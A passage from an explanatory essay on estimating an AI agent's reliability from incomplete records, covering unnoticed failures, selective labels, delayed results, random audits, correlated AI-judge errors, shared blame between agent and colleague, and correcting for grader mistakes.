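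This correction depends heavily on the four easy contracts, each of which represents 20. Had one of them been wrong, the raw rate would have dropped only to 0.55, but the reweighted rate to 0.70. Applying the uniform prior from the Beta calculation also shows this dependence, since the forecasts become 0.83 for easy contracts and 0.50 for hard ones, or 0.77 overall. If she wants an accurate overall figure, she should check an easy contract next, even though a hard one is more likely to contain a mistake.

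Reweighting also assumes that, within each type, the contracts she checked resemble the ones she didn't. If she opened those four easy ones because they looked tidy, the estimate of 0.90 is too high, and adjusting for type won't correct it.

### Silence counted as success

Many records contain only complaints, and the person keeping them treats everything else as a success. If an agent gets 80 of 100 summaries right and its manager notices only half of the 20 failures, she counts the other 90 summaries as successes and records an accuracy of 0.90. A longer record kept the same way would make her more confident in the wrong figure. With 1,000 summaries, her 95% interval would run from 0.88 to 0.92, which excludes the true accuracy of 0.80.

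If every complaint is justified, 0.90 is an upper limit on the success rate. She can estimate the true failure rate by dividing the recorded rate by the share of failures she notices. A recorded rate of 0.10 means a true rate of 0.20 if she notices half the failures, and 0.40 if she notices a quarter.

That share usually varies with the kind of failure. Machine learning researchers study a similar problem, called "positive and unlabeled learning", where only some of the cases of interest ever get a label. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of sick people, whose chance of seeing a doctor depends on their money and symptoms. The chance that a real case gets a label, given its characteristics, is its "propensity score".

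Suppose the manager's ten recorded failures are eight wrong payment dates and two missing clauses. If she notices 80% of wrong dates but only 20% of missing clauses, the system made about ten errors of each kind, even though wrong dates look like the main problem in her records.

The same effect can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a manager records only the failures she notices. One agent is right 80% of the time, but she notices only a quarter of its failures, so its recorded accuracy is 95%. Another is right 90% of the time and makes only obvious mistakes, all of which she notices, so its recorded accuracy is 90%. If she chooses between them by recorded accuracy, she will pick the worse agent.

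### Feedback that arrives only if the agent is used

An agent that nobody uses produces no outcomes, so a bad start can end learning about the agent. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a manager starts from a uniform prior and stops using an agent once her forecast of its success rate falls below 0.5, which happens as soon as failures outnumber successes. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the chance that this ever happens is 0.1 / 0.9, so about 11% of such managers would abandon it, most of them after its first task. A manager who stops after the first task is left with a forecast of 0.33 and never finds out that it is wrong. An agent that is right only 40% of the time might begin with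 a success, but the manager would then keep using it until failures outnumbered successes, which would eventually happen.

Her forecast of 0.33 isn't irrational. If agents' reliabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, those that failed their first task would be right a third of the time on average. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the beliefs of people who update by Bayes' theorem are correct on average even when they sample more after good results. He also shows, for normally distributed payoffs and priors, that most of them end up with a belief below that average. A minority who see good results, keep sampling and discover something excellent raise the average.

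People who simply average the payoffs they have seen can underestimate an option if they sample it less after a bad start, even if they never give up on it entirely. In Denrell's example, payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples two, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners finish with an average below zero. This happens because the first two payoffs count for two-thirds of the final average after an unlucky start, but only a sixth after a lucky one.

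The bias reverses if good results lead to less sampling. A manager who uses an agent more after it succeeds, and always learns the outcome, tends to underrate it. A manager who uses the agent for everything but checks it less after it succeeds tends to overrate it, because the manager sees fewer later results that could correct a lucky start. The more capable AI models in the teammate experiment described earlier reduced their checking in this way.

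Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the hot stove effect. A manager who waits for five results before judging an agent will abandon fewer good agents but keep bad ones for longer, which Denrell and March describe as the drawback of this protection.

The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to evaluate a new system from old decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges who set bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether he would have failed to return. The records therefore can't show directly how an algorithm would have done with these defendants.

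Alexander D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused an applicant whom the loan officers approved. But when the software would have approved someone the officers refused, no loan was made, so there was no repayment record. Suppose the software would approve 100 applicants, and the officers had lent to 70 of them, of whom 63 repaid. The other 30 might all have defaulted or all have repaid, so the repayment rate among the software's choices could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93.

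Differences between decision-makers can narrow that range. A lenient judge releases more defendants, so more outcomes are known for her cases. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with those cases and has the algorithm jail some of the released defendants until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how many of the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge fail to return to court. The comparison is fair only if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

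D'Amour's article explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial in which some people make decisions with an AI system's help and others without it. The trial shows exactly how much the help changes the quality of their decisions. It gives only a range for the quality of the AI system's decisions when it decides alone, but that range is narrower than the one either group's records would give separately.

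Some shortcuts replace the range with an assumption about the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that counted a case as a bad outcome if several decision-makers consistently rejected it. If three managers all refuse to give the agent leases, this method would record failures on leases the agent never saw and treat the managers' shared prejudice as evidence. Another shortcut is to keep only the accepted cases, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution. This measures the agent only on work that people were already willing to give it.

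### Late results

Delay distorts a record when successes and failures take different lengths of time to appear. Suppose again that 80 of 100 summaries are sound. In the first month, colleagues sign off 60 of the sound ones, but only 5 of the 20 faults are discovered, because most payment dates are still far off. The known outcomes give an accuracy of 60/65, or 0.92.

With software repairs, the error can go the other way, making the early success rate too low. If 15 of 20 faulty repairs crash within the month and only 20 of the 80 good ones have run long enough to count as successes, the recorded success rate is 20/35, or 0.57. The two agents are equally good, and both records should settle near 0.80 by the end of the year.

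The simplest correction is to count only tasks old enough for nearly all their outcomes to be known. This removes most of the bias but discards the most recent evidence. Alternatively, the manager can use older work to learn how quickly faults appear. If a quarter of faults appear within a month, five known faults among 100 month-old summaries suggest about 20 in all. Because each known fault represents four, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from roughly 7 to 45. The calculation also depends on faults still appearing at the old pace, which may not be true if colleagues now read the summaries less closely.

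An agent may be replaced before its results arrive. If faults take six months to show and the developer releases a new version every two months, the first full results for version one arrive when version four is released. By then the manager can no longer use version one. She can still use its record as a prior for the new version, but at reduced strength, as after any other update.

Software that learns when to trust an agent has the same difficulty. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a trust indicator built from algorithms that choose among options and learn from the reward after each choice. On three datasets from earlier experiments, following the indicator raised the total reward by 10 to 38%. Those experiments had a known reward for every decision. If each reward took six months to arrive, the indicator would keep repeating its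 early mistakes until the first rewards came in.

### Random audits

In a random audit, someone picks tasks by lottery, regardless of how they look, and checks each one thoroughly. The unchecked outcomes are then "missing at random" by design. If the manager's 20 contracts had been chosen by lottery, she would no longer need the range from 0.18 to 0.98. With a uniform prior, 18 right out of 20 gives a forecast of 0.86 and a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.97 for the agent's reliability.

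To estimate an accuracy near p with a margin of error m, she needs about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m² audits.

| Margin of error (95%) | Audits if accuracy is near 0.90 | Audits if accuracy is near 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 35 | 62 |
| ±0.05 | 139 | 246 |
| ±0.03 | 385 | 683 |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total amount of work unless that total is small. An agent that has done a million tasks needs about as many audits as one that has done ten thousand. For a batch of only 100 contracts, the manager would need about 58 audits instead of 139 for a margin of ±0.05, but 58 is more than half the batch. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, the manager would need about 300 audits with no failures.

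Audits also help correct for failures that go unnoticed. In the example where she missed ten failures among the 90 summaries that seemed fine, a random check of 30 of those summaries would find about three failures, with only about a 1% chance of finding none. She could then estimate the share of failures she usually misses and use it to correct the rest of her record.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives each session of an AI system's work a 10% chance of an audit against the ground truth, so collecting 139 audits takes about 1,400 sessions. The researchers kept the rate constant for simplicity, but suggest that an evaluator could audit more at the start and less later. This suits a manager with a new agent, because the manager knows least about the agent in the first weeks.

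An audit's estimate becomes unreliable when auditors depart from random selection. If an auditor skips the 14 hardest of 139 contracts, a tenth of the outcomes are missing, and the worst-case range for the failure rate widens by 0.10. An auditor who looks for suspicious contracts will find more mistakes per hour, which is useful for fixing them but overstates the failure rate. She can find more mistakes and still estimate the failure rate if she randomly samples suspicious contracts at a higher, known rate and reweights the results to correct for it.

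### Trial use

Audits can't help with an agent the manager has stopped using, because there is no new work to audit. She has to give it more tasks. If the manager who dropped the 90%-accurate agent after one failure gave it ten more, at least six successes would bring her forecast back above 0.5, and the chance of that is 99.8%.

Choosing the trial tasks at random matters here too. If she gives an agent she distrusts only the easiest letters, it can recover its reputation for letters but not for other tasks.

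Trials are risky when the only way to see an outcome is to let it happen. A lender who wants to know whether rejected applicants would repay must lend some of them money, and a court that released defendants at random to test an algorithm would endanger the public. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* distinguishes settings where the decision-maker can still run such trials from those where the data are already fixed. Trials are easier with many AI agents, because people can inspect their work before anyone acts on it. The manager's earlier check of ten summaries against her own is a trial of this kind. It takes up the time she hoped to save, but a wrong summary does no harm.

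### Confidence and agreement as substitutes

When checking is impractical, people sometimes use the agent's own confidence to estimate its accuracy without knowing the right answers. If an agent gives each of the 80 unread summaries a probability of being correct, and those probabilities average 0.92, the manager might take 0.92 as its accuracy. This works only if the agent is right about 92% of the time on such documents when it gives a probability of 0.92.

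A language model's confidence can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a way to improve these figures by using agreement between answers instead of known correct answers. When the researchers calibrated the method on one group of languages and tested it on another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw word probabilities. A variant that relied more directly on word probabilities did well on familiar material, but it was worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one set of maths problems to another. The method's mathematical guarantee also no longer holds when the task changes. The manager would therefore have the least reason to trust the agent's confidence when she gave it a new kind of document.

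Another sign is consistency, meaning the agent gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested this on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 800 finance questions with known answers. They varied each question in several ways, such as by reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and scored how consistent the answers were.

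By their counts, about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. But nearly all the answers were highly consistent, so 60% of the wrong ones were too. In more than three quarters of these cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. The 23,170 observations all come from those 800 questions, which makes the effective sample smaller, and results may differ in other subjects.

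Checking an AI system's answer with a different model works less well than it seems, because models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. People use a similar check when they judge an AI system by how often it agrees with them.

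Suppose the manager's agent and a second model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 75, each is the only one wrong on 5, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, they agree on 84 questions, so their agreement rate overstates the agent's accuracy by four points. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge generally overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones, because it marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. An office that uses last year's model to check this year's may therefore miss the improvement.

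Adding more AI judges helps less than one would expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation among judges deciding which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes provide about as much evidence as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For ten judges built from five smaller models, ρ was 0.21, so their votes provided about as much evidence as those of 3.5 independent judges.

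GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that total above 1.8, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. This doesn't make the weaker group a better choice. A mixed group of eleven judges was worth 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues warn that their measure describes how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict whether the majority is right.

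*Operadic consistency* (2026) reports the best result for estimation without labels, though in a more favourable setting. It uses a consistency score for questions that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers fitted a line relating this score to known accuracy for eleven models, then used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. The predictions were off by about 3 percentage points on average. Fitting the line required the correct answers to the same questions, so that the other eleven models could be scored. The method can therefore estimate a new model's accuracy on a familiar test, but the manager usually needs to know how a familiar agent will do on unfamiliar work.

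A few trusted labels can also correct a large number of unreliable ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an AI judge by two rates: the share of real failures it flags (call it t) and the share of good answers it flags by mistake (u). If the agent's true failure rate is q, the judge flags a share q × t + (1 − q) × u of the work. Solving for q gives:

true failure rate = (share flagged − u) / (t − u)

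Suppose experts check a sample and find that t is 0.8 and u is 0.1. If the judge then flags 24% of a large batch, the estimated failure rate is (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 20%. In the audit study described above, the AI labeller, GPT-5.6 Luna, was right about 82% of the time. If it erred equally often in both directions, then without this correction an agent that was right 90% of the time would appear to be right only about 75% of the time.

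Subtracting a fixed number of points to correct the judge's failure rate can give the wrong answer when the work changes. Suppose harder contracts push the true failure rate up to 40%, and the judge flags 38%. The formula still gives 40%, but subtracting the four points by which the judge previously overstated failures would give 34%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) confirms this in simulations where the agent's accuracy differed between the labelled sample and the new data. Most existing estimates became biased, but the formula's did not.

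The formula assumes that the judge is as good at spotting failures as before. If the harder contracts also cut t from 0.8 to 0.5, the judge flags only 26% of them, and the formula gives a failure rate of 23% when the true rate is 40%. If the manager assumes only that t lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives a range from 23% to 40%. To narrow that range, she needs experts to check some of the new contracts, because the old labels don't measure how well the judge performs on the new ones.

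## When an outcome has more than one possible cause

A random audit shows the manager whether a piece of work was right, but not who was responsible for the result. Suppose the agent picks out the payment dates in each contract and a colleague enters them in the office calendar. The office pays a supplier on time only if both do their tasks correctly. After many contracts, the manager knows every outcome and finds that the office paid on time in 72% of cases.

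### Why more outcomes may not help

Let a be the agent's reliability and h the colleague's. If one party's success on a contract doesn't depend on the other's, the office pays on time with probability h × a. A rate of 0.72 fits a colleague at 0.9 and an agent at 0.8, a colleague at 0.8 and an agent at 0.9, or a perfect colleague and an agent at 0.72. All these pairs make the record equally probable, so by Bayes' theorem the manager should favor one over another only as much as she did before seeing the record. Statisticians say the agent's reliability is "not identified".

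The record does set a lower limit of 0.72 for the agent. If the manager starts with uniform priors for both parties, her forecast for the agent after an endless record at 0.72 is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.99. If she had started out nearly certain that her colleague was perfect, her forecast would be close to 0.72. Two people with different priors may never agree here, although they came to agree after a thousand tasks in the Beta calculation.

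This matters when she wants to give the agent a different partner or let it work alone. If she only wants to know how the same pair will do on the next contract, the answer is 0.72.

Hang and Singh's *Trustworthy Service Selection and Composition* describes a similar difficulty with online services built from other services. Customers often don't know how a service works internally, so they can't tell which part caused a poor result.

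### Changing the partner

The manager can learn more by pairing the agent with someone whose reliability she already knows. If a second colleague enters dates correctly 95% of the time, and the office pays on time in 76% of the contracts he handles, the agent's reliability is 0.76 / 0.95, or 0.80. The first colleague's reliability is then 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90.

Swapping partners whose reliability she doesn't know is less useful, but it lets the manager compare agents. If a second agent works with the first colleague and the office pays on time in 63% of cases, that agent is 0.63 / 0.72, or 87.5%, as reliable as the first, whatever the colleague's reliability. However many agents and colleagues she swaps, she can't learn their actual reliabilities, because multiplying every h by a constant and dividing every a by it would fit the record equally well, as long as no figure rises above 1. One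 partner of known reliability, or a batch of tasks that the agent does alone, is enough to determine the constant.

The calculation assumes that the agent and the colleague fail independently, but a badly scanned contract might cause both to fail. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the agent and 0.9 for the colleague, the office would pay on time in 72% of cases if their failures were independent, 80% if the colleague failed only on contracts where the agent had already failed, and 70% if their failures never coincided.

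The agent's reliability can be estimated more precisely when the second colleague is very reliable. The agent must have succeeded in at least the 76% of cases where the office paid on time, and late payments that were the second colleague's fault alone can make up at most 5% of all cases. The agent's reliability is therefore between 0.76 and 0.81, however the mistakes are related. If the second colleague's reliability is 0.80 and the joint success rate is 0.64, assuming independence again gives 0.80 for the agent, but without that assumption the range is 0.64 to 0.84.

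Mistakes may coincide more as agents improve. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) studies a way of combining a person's predictions with a model's. The method's guarantee depends on a form of independence between the two. As the model approaches the best prediction the data allow, that independence breaks down and the combined predictions become increasingly miscalibrated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models the correlation between human and AI errors as a separate quantity, which is safer than assuming it is zero.

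A partner's reliability may also depend on who they are working with. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed benchmark data with a sample of 667 and found that the ability to solve problems alone was distinct from the ability to solve them with an AI. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and working with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. A colleague who scored 0.95 alone last year may therefore not score 0.95 when working with this agent.

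Published studies often leave out details that a reader needs to work out what caused an outcome. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20 of 86 papers on human-AI teams specified who could see the AI's output. The papers were chosen for variety, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. This detail matters because if a person saw the AI's answer before giving their own, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the AI's.

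### When a person corrects the agent's mistakes

In many offices the person comes after the agent and repairs its work. Let p be the agent's accuracy and r the catch rate, meaning the share of its mistakes that the person finds and fixes. If the person never spoils correct work, the final success rate is:

success = p + (1 − p) × r

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a hypothetical AI that is right 10% of the time on a hard image-labelling task, with explanations that let people tell exactly when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82% with its help, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%. Anyone who judged the AI by the finished labels would think it worked far better for Avery than for Blake.

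The manager has the reverse problem, because she sees the final success rate and wants to find p, the agent's own accuracy. If 96% of finished summaries are right, p could be almost anything up to 0.96.

| Catch rate | Agent's accuracy if 96% of finished work is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |

The better the colleague is at correcting errors, the less the manager can learn about the agent from the finished work. Suppose the manager sees that 96% of the finished summaries are correct and decides that nobody needs to check them any more. If the agent's own accuracy is 0.80, the share of faulty summaries will rise from 4% to 20%.

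She could estimate the catch rate by adding summaries with deliberate mistakes to the colleague's pile. If he catches 40 out of 50, r is about 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.89. Even if the 96% is exact, the agent's accuracy could then be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.88. The estimate also depends on his never spoiling a correct summary. If he spoils 2% of them, the same figures imply an accuracy of 0.89 for the agent instead of 0.80.

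Keeping the agent's drafts is better, because they show what the colleague changed. If 96% of finished summaries are right and the colleague repaired a real mistake in 16% of all summaries, the agent got 80% right by itself, and the manager doesn't need the catch rate. She lacked this information about the two corrected summaries at the start, when she didn't know whether her colleague had fixed a payment date or a comma.

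### Dividing one failure between two parties

Sometimes nobody kept the drafts, and the manager knows only that a payment went out late. If she can reasonably estimate how reliable each party is, she can at least work out who probably failed.

With the colleague at 0.9 and the agent at 0.8, the office pays late 28% of the time. The agent fails 20% of the time, and each failure makes the payment late, so when a payment is late, the chance that the agent failed is 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%. The chance that the colleague failed is 0.10 / 0.28, or 36%. Both failed in 0.02 / 0.28 of late payments, or 7%. The 71% and 36% add up to more than 100% because each includes the cases where both failed.

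She can now use fractional credit, adding the late payment to the agent's record as 0.71 of a failure and 0.29 of a success. Recording a whole failure would count too heavily against the agent, because it picked out the date correctly in 29% of late payments.

To assign fractional credit, the manager needs estimates of each party's reliability, which is what she is trying to find. Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for problems with hidden causes, handles this iteratively. The manager starts by guessing each party's reliability and uses the guesses to divide every failure among the parties. She then adds up the fractional successes to get a new estimate for each party, divides the failures again using the new estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Each round leaves the record at least as probable under her estimates as it was before. Klos and La Poutré designed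 a related method for agents that receive only aggregate feedback.

Suppose 72 of 100 payments were on time, and the manager's first guess is 0.9 for the colleague and 0.5 for the agent. She calculates that the agent did its part in only 9% of the late cases, which raises its estimate to about 0.75 and the colleague's to 0.95. After a few more rounds, the estimates settle at 0.76 for the agent and 0.95 for the colleague. If she had guessed the same figure for both, they would have settled at 0.85 each. A first guess of 0.8 for the agent and 0.9 for the colleague wouldn't change. Each result fits the record perfectly, so the differences between them come only from her first guess, even though the algorithm makes the figures look more precise.

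Another 100 payments with the partner known to be 95% reliable, 76 of them on time, would fix this. Almost any first guess would then lead to estimates of 0.8 for the agent and 0.9 for the first colleague. But if the first guess is that the colleague never fails, the algorithm attributes every late payment they share to the agent, and the colleague's estimate stays at 1.0. The agent's estimate then settles at 0.76 instead of 0.8, even though the record contains enough evidence to correct it. First guesses should therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1.

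Engineers have worked on the same problem, which they call "masked" causes of failure, since at least the 1980s. A technician may know that one of two parts made a machine stop but not have the time or money to find out which. *Reliability Estimation in Coherent Systems* (2018) gives a worked example of ten machines with three components each. Four of the failures can be traced to a single component, and these help to interpret the other six, which can be traced only to a pair.

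When no cause is known, there can be many possible explanations. *Estimation of component reliability from superposed renewal processes* (2018) considers a system with 16 components and three failures, which could have happened in 4,096 ways. It uses expectation-maximisation and keeps the problem manageable by assuming that all the components follow the same pattern of failure. This is reasonable for 16 copies of one part. In the office example, the manager would have to assume that the agent and the colleague are equally reliable, which would give 0.85 for each.

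If the manager investigates only some of the late payments, she should choose them at random. Much of the work reviewed in *Reliability of components of coherent systems* (2017) assumes that the cause is equally likely to stay hidden whichever component failed. That may not be true in an office. Suppose that of 28 late payments, the agent alone caused 18, the colleague alone caused 8 and both failed in 2. If the manager traces half of the agent's 18, because the agent leaves a log, but only a quarter of the colleague's 8, she attributes 9 to the agent and 2 to the colleague. The agent then appears to have caused 82% of the failures with a single cause, when the true figure is 69%. With AI agents, a log of every step can help to locate a failure, but reading the log correctly is a separate problem.

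### Difficult tasks and luck

A failure may be nobody's fault if the contract was unusually hard, or if the agent guessed wrong between two readings of an ambiguous clause.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. One agent's score isn't enough to separate the two, since an agent that scores 80% may be good or may have had easy contracts. But if other agents have done the same contracts, their results help show how hard those contracts were. Suppose last year's agent got 90% of these contracts right and the new one gets 80%. On harder contracts that last year's agent got right only half the time, the model predicts that the new one would be right about 31% of the time.

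*AI Measurement Science* recommends this approach for AI models, arguing that average test accuracy is little help in explaining why a model succeeds or predicting how it will do elsewhere. Riedl and Weidmann used a version of it so that people who happened to get easier questions wouldn't seem more able.

TrueSkill, the rating system Microsoft built for games on Xbox Live, estimates each player's skill from team wins and losses, accounting for teammates, difficulty and luck together. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel give each new player's skill a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 8.3. A player's performance in a game is their skill plus a random amount, representing luck, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher total wins.

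After a two-team game, leaving draws aside, each winner's mean rises by:

rise = (σ² / c) × v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the belief about that player's skill, and c is the standard deviation of the difference between the two teams' performances. The last term, v, measures how surprising the win was. It is 0.80 for an evenly matched game and 0.11 for a win that was 95% likely.

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran team up and beat two other veterans. All four players have an estimated skill of 25, but the standard deviation of each veteran's estimate is only 2. The win raises the newcomer's estimate by 4.5 points and the winning veteran's by 0.3. The newcomer gets most of the credit because their skill is the least certain, not because anyone observed that they played better. If the pair had lost, the newcomer would likewise have taken most of the blame.

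The change in the newcomer's rating depends on how difficult the opponents are to beat. If the two losing veterans had means of 15 instead of 25, the newcomer's mean would rise by only 0.6 points after beating them but fall by 11.6 after losing to them. The change also depends on luck, which the model represents as a random part of each performance. In a game where that part is twice as large, beating evenly matched opponents would raise the newcomer's mean by 2.9 points instead of 4.5. Herbrich and colleagues found that players' estimated skills were close together in games of chance such as UNO and widely spread in realistic racing games.

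Tested on thousands of games from the trial version of the shooting game Halo 2, TrueSkill put the two sides in the wrong order in 32.4% of one-against-one games and 38.2% of games between teams of eight. An adapted version of Elo, the older chess rating system, did slightly worse, at 33.2% and 39.5%. These error rates are hard to judge, because even a perfect system would be wrong half the time about evenly matched games.

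With teams of four, TrueSkill did slightly worse than Elo, at 35.2% against 34.9%, and it was also poor at identifying evenly matched games between such teams. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that adding up individual performances may be the wrong model, since most of these games were Capture the Flag, where players take different roles. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) criticizes TrueSkill more generally for ignoring how teammates interact. A brilliant attacker may be worth little without a defender. The same problem can arise with AI agents, since a careful agent may be of little use to a colleague who doesn't read what it writes.

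TrueSkill also relies on players changing teams. If two players always played together, the results would show only the sum of their skills, and the estimated split between them would depend on the prior. *Skill Issues* (2024) describes a later version, TrueSkill 2, that also uses each player's own performance in the match, their experience and their tendency to quit. Keeping the agent's drafts similarly provides evidence about its own contribution.

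### Fair shares and causal effects

Credit can also mean a share of a reward, but a fair share is not an estimate of reliability. The usual way to calculate a fair share is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join the team, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

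Suppose the colleague gets 90% of summaries right alone, the agent gets 80% right alone, and together they get 96% right. The agent adds 0.80 if it joins first and 0.06 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.43. The colleague's is the average of 0.90 and 0.16, or 0.53. The two values add up to 0.96.

A causal estimate compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without the agent, the colleague would have got 90% right, so the agent's effect is 6 percentage points. The manager can measure that effect by giving the colleague the agent's help on a random half of the contracts. If the colleague chose when to use it, the two groups of contracts might differ in difficulty.

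Of the agent's three figures, the manager should use 0.06 to decide whether the agent is worth paying for while her colleague stays, and 0.80 to decide whether it can work alone. The Shapley value of 0.43 would help her divide a bonus, but it is not a forecast. In the payments example, where neither party can achieve anything alone, both would have a Shapley value of 0.36 whether the agent's reliability was 0.72, 0.8 or 1.

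The case for Shapley values is that they are the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, someone who contributes nothing must get nothing, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, and the credit for two results together must equal the sum of the credit for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that Shapley values are still the only such rule when the same result could have been produced in several ways. Under these conditions, credit can't depend on ways of producing the result that nobody used.

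Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove that such credit can reward bad choices. A programmer might be able to build a feature worth 5 by herself, or one worth 100 with someone else's library, which would supply all of that value. Fair credit gives her 5 for the first and nothing for the second, so she builds the worse one. If the manager ranked agents by their Shapley values, an agent that sensibly passed a hard lease to a specialist could rank below one that handled it badly itself. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dropping the fourth condition removes the conflict. One rule that then works is to share the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version of the result, though this is crude and other rules work too.

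Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found another problem with using Shapley values to divide blame, which is that an agent can improve the team's result and be blamed more for it. Suppose a colleague never checks the agent's work. A detailed summary is worth 1 if someone checks it and 0 if nobody does, while a short one is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent switches from detailed summaries to short ones, the result rises from 0 to 0.1, but the agent's blame rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Nearly all the blame fell on the colleague when the summaries were detailed, because checking them would have rescued the result. Checking a short summary would make no difference, so the agent shares the blame.

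Triantafyllou and colleagues also examined a simpler rule that assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made if the others had still acted as they did. This rule never penalizes an agent for doing better. But if either of two agents could have prevented a failure alone, both receive blame for the whole loss, and if they could have prevented it only by acting together, neither receives any.

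Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) estimates how the outcome would have changed if some of an agent's actions had been different, then uses Shapley values to divide that effect among the actions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an effect among several agents in much the same way. Even if the rule for dividing the effect is fair, the result is only as accurate as the estimate of what would have happened.

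### When the grader makes mistakes

A grading error may also cause a recorded failure. Suppose an automatic grader passes 90% of correct summaries and 20% of incorrect ones. If 69% of all summaries pass, the earlier correction for an unreliable judge, applied to passes instead of failures, gives a true accuracy of (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it for medical screening tests in 1978.

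Here the raw pass rate happens to be only one point off. With this grader, an agent that is right 95% of the time would pass 86.5% of the time, and one that is right 30% of the time would pass 41%. Grading mistakes narrow the gap between agents' scores, making good agents look worse than they are and bad ones look better.

The grader's errors also make individual failures harder to interpret. If the agent is 70% accurate, 23% of the summaries that the grader fails are correct, and this share rises to 70% if the agent is 95% accurate. A manager who investigates the recorded failures of the more accurate agent should therefore expect most of them to be the grader's mistakes.

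The correction becomes less certain when the grader's own error rates are estimates. Suppose experts estimate those rates by checking 50 correct summaries and 50 incorrect ones, and the grader then marks 1,000 new summaries. If the rates were exact, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy of 70% would be about 4 points. Because the rates are estimates, the margin is about 10 points. Marking a million summaries would hardly reduce that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 summaries the experts checked.

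The manager might do better without the grader. If the experts checked 100 randomly chosen summaries and counted the correct ones, the margin of error would be about 9 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows when a grader is worth using for this kind of estimate. A grader that recognises correct and incorrect work equally well must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the agent is right half the time. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the grader must be right about 93% of the time.

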